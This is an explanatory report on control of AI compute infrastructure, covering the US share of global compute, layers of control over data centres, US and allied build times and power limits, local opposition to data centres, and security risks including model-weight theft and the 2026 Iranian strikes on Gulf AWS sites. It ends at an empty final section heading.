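# US-led AI coalitions and how other countries gain influence over AI infrastructure

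## Who controls the computers that run advanced AI?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in very large buildings called data centres. The processing power of these chips is called compute. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and American companies own most of it wherever it is. Other governments want influence over these computers because they expect their economies and armed forces to depend on them. Some are paying for their own data centres, and some have joined Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025.

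An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses AI chips and the cooling, cabling and electrical equipment they need. Engineers measure its size by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). By December 2025, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on more than 200 MW, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. The paper values a more ordinary American site of 100 MW at roughly $10 billion over its life, and most of the cost of building one goes on chips and servers.

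AI chips differ in speed, so a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts usually convert chips into "H100-equivalents", named after Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2023. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, does this by comparing how many simple calculations each chip can perform per second. A million of Google's seventh-generation chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

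AI chips are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through the chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference is running the finished model for users, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Training needs many fast chips in one place, which can be far from the developer. Distance matters more for inference, because delays irritate users of services such as voice assistants and moving data costs money. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that older chips are often good enough for inference. A country can therefore host a lot of AI hardware and still have nowhere to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

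### The layers of control

Control over the computers that run advanced AI has several layers, and a different party can hold each one. Suppose a 100 MW data centre stands outside Tampere, Finland, too small to train a frontier model today but ample for running one. A Finnish fund owns the land and the building. An American cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, owns the chips and runs the site, making it the operator. A developer in San Francisco rents half the machines and keeps a copy of its newest model's weights on them. A German insurer and the Finnish health service pay the developer to use the model but have no direct access to the hardware.

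| Layer | Who holds it in the example | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Finland | Inspect the site, apply its laws, cut the power |
| Operator | American cloud company | Choose the customers, see who uses the machines, switch them off |
| Chips | Nvidia, its suppliers, and the governments that license exports | Withhold the next generation of chips |
| Model weights | San Francisco developer | Change the model or withdraw it |
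| Access to the model as a service | The developer as seller | Set prices and terms, drop a customer |

If the Finnish government decides that the insurer's use of the model breaks Finnish law, it can send inspectors, fine the operator and, as a last resort, disconnect the site. It cannot easily keep the service running against the wishes of the other parties. If Washington orders the cloud company to drop the insurer, the company will probably comply because it answers to American law, and the insurer will lose its service even though nothing in Tampere has changed. The developer could also cut off the insurer by removing its name from a list. Chip makers' influence takes longer to have an effect because installed chips keep working. But the site will get the next generation of chips only if Nvidia sells them and the US government grants a licence where its rules require one.

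International law allows more than one state to claim jurisdiction over the same computers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most relevant principles. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies, even for what they do abroad. The US Cloud Act of 2018 applies the nationality principle, letting American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever the server is. China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. Richardson and colleagues stress that real control also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. They also point out that American operators, unlike export controls, give Washington a hold on machines that have already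 left the country. American firms run close to half, by value, of the foreign data centre projects they catalogued.

Real sites can be more complicated than the Finnish one. Epoch AI noted that Oracle was expected to lease the Abilene cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is to build a 5 GW campus and operate it with several American companies. A claim that a country or company "has" a certain amount of compute is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which layer it refers to.

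*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a later paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, has a shorter list. Its three questions are how much AI compute a country has on its territory, what nationality the data centres' owners are, and what nationality the chipmakers are. Weights and access belong on the list too, because a country could do well on all three questions and still depend on a foreign developer for the model itself, unless it ran one whose weights anyone could download.

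### How the world's compute is distributed

According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth. The estimate relies on customs records, which can be used this way because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. 何 also reports that the American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful, which is why its share of compute was only about 10%.

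Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of the capacity at any moment is less than a year old, so whoever receives this year's chips soon holds most of the total.

Many writers still use older figures that give the United States about three-quarters of AI compute in 2025 and China about 15%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union under 5% for the same year. The American and Chinese shares come from a database of about 500 large computing clusters, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The database covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, according to the disclaimer in Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, and Epoch has since retired it. The customs records, a quite different kind of evidence, give nearly the same American share, so that figure looks solid. China's share is less certain.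 Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute China has.

Other counts show a much smaller gap between the two countries. S&P Global gives the United States 39% and China 22% of the power available to computing equipment in data centres. In September 2026 Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put their shares of all computing capacity at 46% and 21% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). These figures include the machines behind email, shopping and banking, most of which are of little use for training or running a frontier model. The narrower measure is therefore the right one for judging who controls advanced AI, and by that measure the gap is very wide.

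The United States also leads in the largest individual data centres. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had counted more than 60 giant AI data centres, some still under construction, with capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Three were in China. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

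Ownership is more concentrated still. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to some five million H100s, with nearly four million of that coming from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known model developers, rent almost all the compute they use. Together with Elon Musk's xAI, they probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

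The companies that own the computers depend on chip makers. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of total compute, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. Some of the companies needed to make chips are outside the United States. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips of every kind and needs lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

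### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Shares of a world total hide the fact that most countries have none of it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues were the first to map this. In October 2023 they listed every "region" (a group of linked data centres near one city) that six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered to customers, and noted which Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, had AI chips of any kind. The newest chip at the time, the H100, was available in eight American regions and one Dutch one.

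"Compute North vs. Compute South" sorted countries into three groups by the AI chips available in their public cloud regions. The "Compute North" was 17 countries, including the United States and China, with chips good enough for training. The "Compute South" was 13 countries with only an older chip, the 2017 V100, which is better suited to inference. All other countries were in the "Compute Desert", with no public cloud AI compute. The groups matched wealth only roughly. India was in the Compute North, Switzerland was in the Compute South, and the Compute Desert included some rich countries as well as the poorest.

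Export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why Chile or South Africa had none. The ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed offered other reasons. New chips probably reach American customers first. Few customers train large models, so cloud companies gain by concentrating the best chips in a few places, and they chose places where those customers already were. Developers elsewhere could send their training jobs to the United States with little disadvantage, which kept the US lead in place. Inference spread out more because distance causes delays.

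Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that the groups matter because of what each can regulate. A country in the Compute North could demand an audit of a model's data and algorithms before anyone trains it there. A country in the Compute South can decide which systems run in its territory, though it has little say in how developers build them. Countries in the Compute Desert can do neither through their territory, and only the richer ones have the money or diplomatic weight to compensate. The power to demand audits looks weaker than it sounds, because if training jobs move to America so easily, a developer who dislikes the audit can move the job.

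The census has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It counts regions regardless of how many chips they contain, so it gave China more AI regions than the United States (27 against 22) at a time when China had far less compute. It also leaves out Google's own chips and private clusters such as those Meta builds for itself. The map is therefore better evidence of which countries had any compute than of how much they had.

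The Oxford group has since repeated the exercise with nine cloud companies, including European ones. They found AI compute in 33 countries, of which 24 had hardware for training and nine had hardware only for inference, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Of 132 computing hubs, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union.

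Unlike the first count, the new one also covers who operates the hubs. American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, as GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reported in September 2026. At least 61 of the American-run hubs must be outside the United States. The European Union hosts more hubs than the United States, but European companies run fewer than one in twenty worldwide.

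The American government intends to keep its lead. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the country to have 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). President Macron of France would rather countries such as India, Brazil and Canada pooled their compute and money and depended on neither superpower.

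People who want the United States to lead in AI disagree about where frontier data centres should be built and who should have a say over them. Some would keep most of these data centres, and the power to govern them, in the United States. Others, including Phillips-Robins and colleagues, argue that no single democracy can build all the infrastructure alone, and would spread the data centres across a broad coalition of American partners.

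## Can the United States build enough AI data centres at home?

The main result of the financial model in "The Compute Coalition" is that companies building AI data centres care most about how soon they can switch the chips on. Phillips-Robins and colleagues base much of their case for American partnerships on this result. The model estimates what one 100 MW data centre would be worth to a large technology company if it were built in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

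The model calculates the site's worth as what it would earn over twelve years minus what it would spend, including on chips, construction, electricity and taxes, plus an estimate of the value of the business after that. It discounts future money by about 6% a year, since a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. In the model, the site rents out Nvidia's GB200 chips at an initial $10 an hour, keeps them busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. The result is the average of two versions, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs on its own gas turbines until the connection arrives.

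For a US site the result is roughly $10 billion. The authors then changed one condition at a time and recorded the loss.

| Change at a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 |
| Opening a year late | 543 |
| Electricity at double the price | 441 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |
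| A hot climate, which raises cooling costs | 60 |

A company would gain by paying twice the usual American price for electricity if that let it open a data centre a year sooner.

Most of the loss comes from receiving income later. The site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A delay postpones this income but does not eliminate it, because the owner also buys the chips later and the twelve years start later. At a 6% discount rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion. This calculation gives a loss of $566 million, close to the model's $543 million. Companies with a cost of capital above 6% lose more.

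Delays can also add to financing costs. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, which limits how much money a delayed site ties up, but developers who borrow often have to arrange the loans in advance and pay interest while they wait. AI developers also lose months in which they could have trained a better model and won customers with it. The $543 million estimate excludes this loss because it covers only the rent the chips would earn. Speed may therefore matter even more to OpenAI or Anthropic than the table suggests.

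Other local costs matter less because most of the money goes on equipment that costs about the same everywhere. Bank of America estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost of a current AI data centre, though the model uses Epoch AI's figure of about 70%. Land is around 1%. Construction and labour cost far less in India than in the United States, yet India ranks lower because its projects take longer.

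### Build times and rankings

Once a project has its main permits and a settled source of power, getting the first chips running takes an estimated 22 months or so in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Every site then needs about another year to reach full capacity. The American figure is the average of 18 months for sites with their own turbines and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid.

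The ranking by value closely follows these times, and modest changes in them alter the order. The UAE ranks first and the United States second, with a site in the UAE worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. The ranking leaves out the effects of the 2026 war with Iran. The United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if its projects took a year longer, and would rise to first if they took nine months less. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster.

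Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions "necessarily tentative", and with reason. Much of the relevant information is proprietary, and they describe their build times as subjective estimates. They have moderate-to-high confidence in the American estimate and less in the others. Their estimate of 39 months for Indian sites that wait for the grid relies mainly on two projects by one company. The model also discounts money in whole years, which makes some results change abruptly. For example, a six-month delay costs $353 million, well over half the cost of a full year's delay. The model also leaves out India's planned twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators, which in an optimistic case could put India above the United States.

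A bigger weakness is that the paper assumes a data centre earns the same income in every country. By its figures, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. In its check of cloud prices for an older generation of chips, most of the ten countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's prices were 23% higher. Price differences that large could reorder the list as easily as a year's delay could. The finding that speed matters more than electricity prices or taxes is more reliable because it comes from comparing versions of the same site.

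The ranking shows where a company would gain most from its next data centre, but not how many data centres the United States has room for. The evidence on that comes from outside the model.

### Is there enough electricity?

AI data centres will probably draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, according to an Epoch AI estimate that the paper cites. If the United States kept its share of nearly three-quarters, it would need about 75 GW, including existing capacity. From 2000 to 2023, the whole country added only around 50 GW of capacity that can run continuously, on one estimate. Growth has since picked up, but new projects face long waits. New power sources that joined the grid in 2023 had waited five years on average, compared with less than two years from 2000 to 2007. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way to users, take more than two years to arrive in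 North America. In Northern Virginia, long a centre of the industry, a new data centre may wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

Real demand for data centre power is hard to judge from the connection queue. Developers have asked American utilities to connect 1,066 GW of data centres, equal to about 83% of the country's large-scale generating capacity, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28% of the requested capacity. Developers often file the same project with several utilities, and speculators reserve places in the queue without having a site or a customer. When the utility Exelon began requiring financial guarantees, the data centre load it considered highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW.

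Much of what developers have announced will therefore open late or never be built. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that at least 16 GW was due to open in the United States during the year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Builds take 12 to 18 months, so most of the rest could not have opened on time. Analysts at the financial firm Bernstein judged about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible, according to *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Neither figure shows that the country will run short of data centres, because the announcements were so inflated that even a third of the 1,066 GW announced would be several times what AI needs worldwide in 2030.

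Actual construction is a better guide, but estimates of it differ widely. The consultancy ABI Research counts 70 GW under way in the United States, most of which it expects to go ahead (*2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction*, 2026). BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found just over 23 GW under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States (Arnold, 2026). Building has sped up since then, but hardly enough to explain the gap, so the two firms are probably counting different things. If ABI Research's figure is roughly right, the United States has already started building most of the capacity it would need by 2030, although not all of what it has started is for AI.

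American builders have also been fast. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as the largest, with 1,246 MW for its computers alone, followed by Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824 MW. The next two are also American. Amazon had nearly 500 MW running at New Carlisle within eighteen months. By contrast, a 720 MW data centre in Northumberland, England, will not be complete until 2036, about nine years after work starts.

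These are the quickest builders in the country, however, and their build times are understated. Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show work on the land, which leaves out the months a developer spends looking for a site and a power supply. Using the same data, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found averages of 13 months for American sites with on-site power and 25 months for those on the grid. They added five months to each in their own estimates because queues are lengthening and the database over-represents large, fast projects.

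On-site gas turbines explain much of the speed of American data-centre construction, because they cut a year or more from the wait for power. About 30% of planned American data centres expect to generate some of their own power. The turbines cost more to run than a grid connection and pollute the air nearby, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Sites with their own turbines still need permission for their fuel supply. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and the company issued a legal notice to protect itself if the project is late or fails, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

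There are cheaper ways to power new data centres. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could take on about 110 GW of new data centres if those sites cut their power use 1% of the time. Texas lets power plants connect before all the upgrades to its lines are finished, and connecting them takes two to three years, compared with typically five to seven elsewhere in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend both measures to governments that want to catch up. These measures would also help the United States build more at home, which weakens the claim that physical limits force it to go abroad.

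### Local opposition

The speed of American data centre construction has also depended on developers' freedom to choose places that welcome them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warned in June 2026 that this freedom was under threat, and local votes five months later strongly supported the warning. On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and favoured new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres by two to one and removed the mayor and two other commissioners, who had approved a Meta project a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

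Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by roughly 100 to 1, according to an opposition group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), but the money did not help the industry much. An organiser in northern Florida said that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Water use and air pollution are other common complaints.

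Many of the measures are narrower than headlines about bans suggest. Some last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have their approvals. But the most common type, especially in the Midwest, effectively bans frontier AI data centres by capping a site's electrical demand at about 25 MW. This cap is a quarter of the size of the data centre in the Carnegie model and about 2% of Colossus 2.

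Estimates of how much construction local opposition has stopped differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, while companies expected to open 38 GW by 2027. ABI Research reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about $130 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2026. The Tom's Hardware count covers only delays caused by formal bans. Opponents also stop or delay projects through lawsuits and hostile hearings, and many developers withdraw before a ban is passed, so ABI's figure is probably closer to the real effect.

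Texas is the state to watch. Epoch AI's database covers 15 large AI sites there, more than twice as many as in any other state, and the Carnegie estimate of 24 months assumes a state as welcoming as Texas. In November Texans elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, as FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports, but she may not get one. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in 2026, and the governor vetoed it even though she agreed that a pause would be appropriate, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In Ohio, campaigners hope to put a constitutional ban on sites above 25 MW to voters in 2027. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at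 new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

The Carnegie model understates this problem because it measures time only after a project has its permits, and local opposition mostly blocks or delays projects before that point. When a town refuses a data centre, this doesn't lengthen the 24 months, because the model never counts the project.

ABI Research expects new construction to slow sharply from 2027 and considers the 276 GW still in planning most at risk. Sites that already have approvals may gain, because they will face fewer new competitors. The votes therefore threaten data centres due to open in 2029 or later much more than those opening in the next two years.

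### Customers who need computers nearby

Some demand will be met abroad regardless of where power is available. Many countries have privacy and data laws that require companies to process certain information within their borders, so a bank or hospital there cannot send all its data to the United States. Distance also slows responses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that this delay hardly matters for most uses of AI today, but they expect it to matter more for industrial robots, self-driving cars and live translation. Cloud companies have built data centres around the world over the past two decades for the same reasons.

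Data laws and network delays are the strongest support for the claim that the United States cannot do everything at home, because neither new power lines nor greater public support in Ohio would remove them. They apply only to inference, since a developer can train a model in Indiana and then run copies of it in Frankfurt or Mumbai. They are good reasons to spread out the machines that serve users, but have little bearing on where the giant training sites should go.

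### What allies would add

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose network of partners, rather than a formal organisation, to make it easier to build in one another's countries. They think the partners could make up for American limits.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but the United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone, well ahead of China. Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has wind and hydropower, and Australia has sun. Cold weather in northern countries helps with cooling, but in the model a hot climate costs a site only $60 million, so early access to power is worth much more than a cold climate.

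Total generation is a poor measure of spare power because homes and factories already use most of it. Waiting times for a grid connection are a better measure, and they are long in many allied countries. A data centre can wait up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in the United Kingdom, compared with one to three in the United States as a whole. *Parallel Visions, Shared Pressures* (Miller, Giraud-Reeves and colleagues, 2025) concluded that most governments lack the energy systems, planning tools and capital to expand quickly. The list of useful partners for the next few years is therefore short, with Canada and Finland near the top. India could join them if it built faster.

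Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that if many countries share the construction, voters in each will feel less burdened and politicians will find the benefits easier to defend. They offer no evidence for this, and a recent case in Finland, one of the most attractive countries in the Carnegie ranking, suggests otherwise. The Week reports that Google had to halt work on two data centres there after a local outcry led to an environmental review. Residents near a proposed site tend to object to the noise and the effect on their bills, and construction in other countries may not ease those concerns.

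Allied money may be more useful than it first appeared. Europe's listed companies are worth about $18 trillion, and Norway's state investment fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's building plans that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding frontier compute. But in June it had calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Hindustan Times reported that borrowing costs rose in the autumn and lenders grew warier of smaller AI cloud companies. Investors with long horizons, such as Norway's fund, could provide some of the missing finance while the data centres stayed in the United States.

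ABI Research expects some large training sites to move to the Nordic countries, Canada and the Gulf, and others to remote American campuses with their own power. Allies cannot make up the US shortfall immediately. Carnegie estimates that most of the ten countries need two to three years to get a site running after approval, so a project approved in January 2027 would open in 2029 or 2030 and reach full capacity a year later. Until then, most new frontier capacity will probably come from American sites that already have permits.

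## Is AI more secure when its data centres stay in one country?

Even where a partner country could host frontier data centres quickly, some American security analysts want to keep the most important ones in the United States. They fear that a foreign site would make it easier for someone to steal a model, bomb the machines or hold them hostage, and harder for Washington to oversee what happens inside. Phillips-Robins and colleagues instead expect infrastructure spread over many democracies to be more resilient.

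### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists the likely thieves as foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders. It also warns of intruders who stay hidden and watch or alter a model. Some chips are worth stealing too, and Nvidia's H100 is small enough to smuggle. The paper gives no example of weights stolen from a foreign site and leaves the likelihood of theft to later papers.

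Each new site brings in engineers, guards and suppliers whom a spy could bribe, threaten or fool. Suppose, for illustration, that any site holding a model's weights has a 2% chance each year of having them stolen. If ten sites hold them and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. To bring the total back to 2%, common security standards would have to cut the risk at each site to about 0.2%, and one careless member could undo the others' work.

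The security of a model depends more on how many copies exist than on how many countries host them. A developer that runs its model at ten sites in Texas has much the same security problem as one that runs it at ten sites across several countries. A foreign site also adds the risk that the host government's officers will recruit local staff or demand entry.

Advocates of building data centres in more countries have proposed ways to reduce the security risk. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan (2025) recommends that the United States work through standard-setting bodies to strengthen data centre security. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose joint security research and common rules for reporting incidents, so that operators in Canada, for example, could learn from a break-in attempt in Finland.

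AI know-how can also leak without passing through a foreign data centre, so keeping data centres in one country does not prevent every leak. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and R1 performed about as well. Egan reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's answers, a technique called distillation, or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

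Stolen weights also lose value quickly. Egan cites research showing that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so after two years a rival needs only an eighth as much. A thief gains most from the newest model, so the security risk depends heavily on which models a developer sends abroad.

### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged structures and cut power, and that the water used to put out the fires did further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian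 drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the consultancy Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

Amazon had prepared for accidents. It groups its data centres into regions of at least three zones, each with its own power, cooling and network connections. The zones are up to 100 km apart, and the others can take over if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region at once.

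About 60 AWS services failed or slowed down, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The disruption affected customers of three large Emirati banks, the ride and delivery app Careem, and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan. Amazon told its customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

A second Bahrain site suffered damage in April. By September Amazon had given up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain and data in one of the three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what the backup arrangements there could withstand, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku*. Most customers had restored their services elsewhere from copies stored far away. Amazon stopped billing in the affected regions and had issued $150 million in credits by the end of April. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes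 on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that Amazon would next update its Bahrain customers in early 2027.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the military keeps its sensitive workloads in the United States, but that the strikes may have affected contractors' data. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for treating investment in these sites as a test of loyalty and then using the sites for military purposes. Whether or not the Guards' claim about Bahrain is true, a host country can become a target because of what its American tenants do, or what an enemy believes they do.

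Threats have continued since. On 31 March Iran named 18 companies it considered legitimate targets, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and the Emirati company G42. In April its armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, the $30 billion, 1 GW first phase of the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain facility with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear plant. Neither Amazon nor any American or Bahraini official confirmed the attack, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), and Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was already offline.

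A ceasefire signed in June soon broke down, and American forces have struck Iranian targets periodically since, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone who gives money, land or energy to AI firms that he accuses of aiding attacks on Iran. On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that if the United States resumed the war, strikes on American data centres in the region could set off a crisis worse than 1929. Stephen N R (2026) points out in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence for damage on that scale, and that the United States does not depend on the Gulf for its AI. Iran has already hit several data centres, so the threat to the buildings is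 credible even though Rezaei's economic forecast hardly is.

### Insurance and later building

The price of insuring Gulf property against war rose about nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, according to an estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. It was still high in December, when the Greek newspaper *Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported increases of up to twenty-fold. The newspaper also reported that the French bank Natixis, the main lender to two data centres in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, that serve Google, made their owner buy cover against political violence as part of a refinancing. The owner now pays several per cent of the insured value, compared with less than 1% before the war. Natixis also asked Google's parent company to widen the clause on events beyond anyone's control, but the company refused.

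The shortage of war insurance may matter more than its price. A broker at the insurance firm WTW said that a project able to get $250 million of war cover last year would now struggle to find more than $50 million. The lower figure is less than 0.2% of the cost of Stargate UAE. Owners of the largest AI sites must therefore bear almost all of the war risk themselves or persuade a government to bear it.

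Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran two war scenarios through their financial model, in which the UAE narrowly led the United States in peacetime. In the milder one, the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs, excluding computers, by 10% and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of capital spending. A site in the UAE is then worth 1.7% less than one in the United States. In a long war, with a year's delay, a 20% rise in building costs and a 1% premium, the UAE ranks sixth out of ten countries, 7.8% behind. The model leaves out the risk that a missile destroys the site, so both figures probably understate the UAE's disadvantage.

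Construction has nonetheless continued. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found no broad halt to major projects worth more than $100 billion. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were due by the end of the year, and Microsoft announced in September that it would spend more than $10 billion on technology in the Gulf by 2030, though only $2 billion of that was new. Tahir Gok, a consultant on the region's data centres, said that several developers' boards had become more cautious about making further commitments. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which was to be the campus's first tenant and eventually take 20% of it, had still not signed a lease in September. Companies are finishing projects they had already started, which is weaker evidence of confidence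 than new orders would be.

The Emirati government is reconsidering the design of the 5 GW project. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that it would probably become a network of sites across the country, and that officials were considering air defences and some underground halls (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Officials are also considering caverns in the northern mountains for military data. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Protection costs money, and the Brookings researchers doubt that jammers, reinforced walls and interceptors can reliably stop long waves of cheap drones.

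### Build at home, or in many places?

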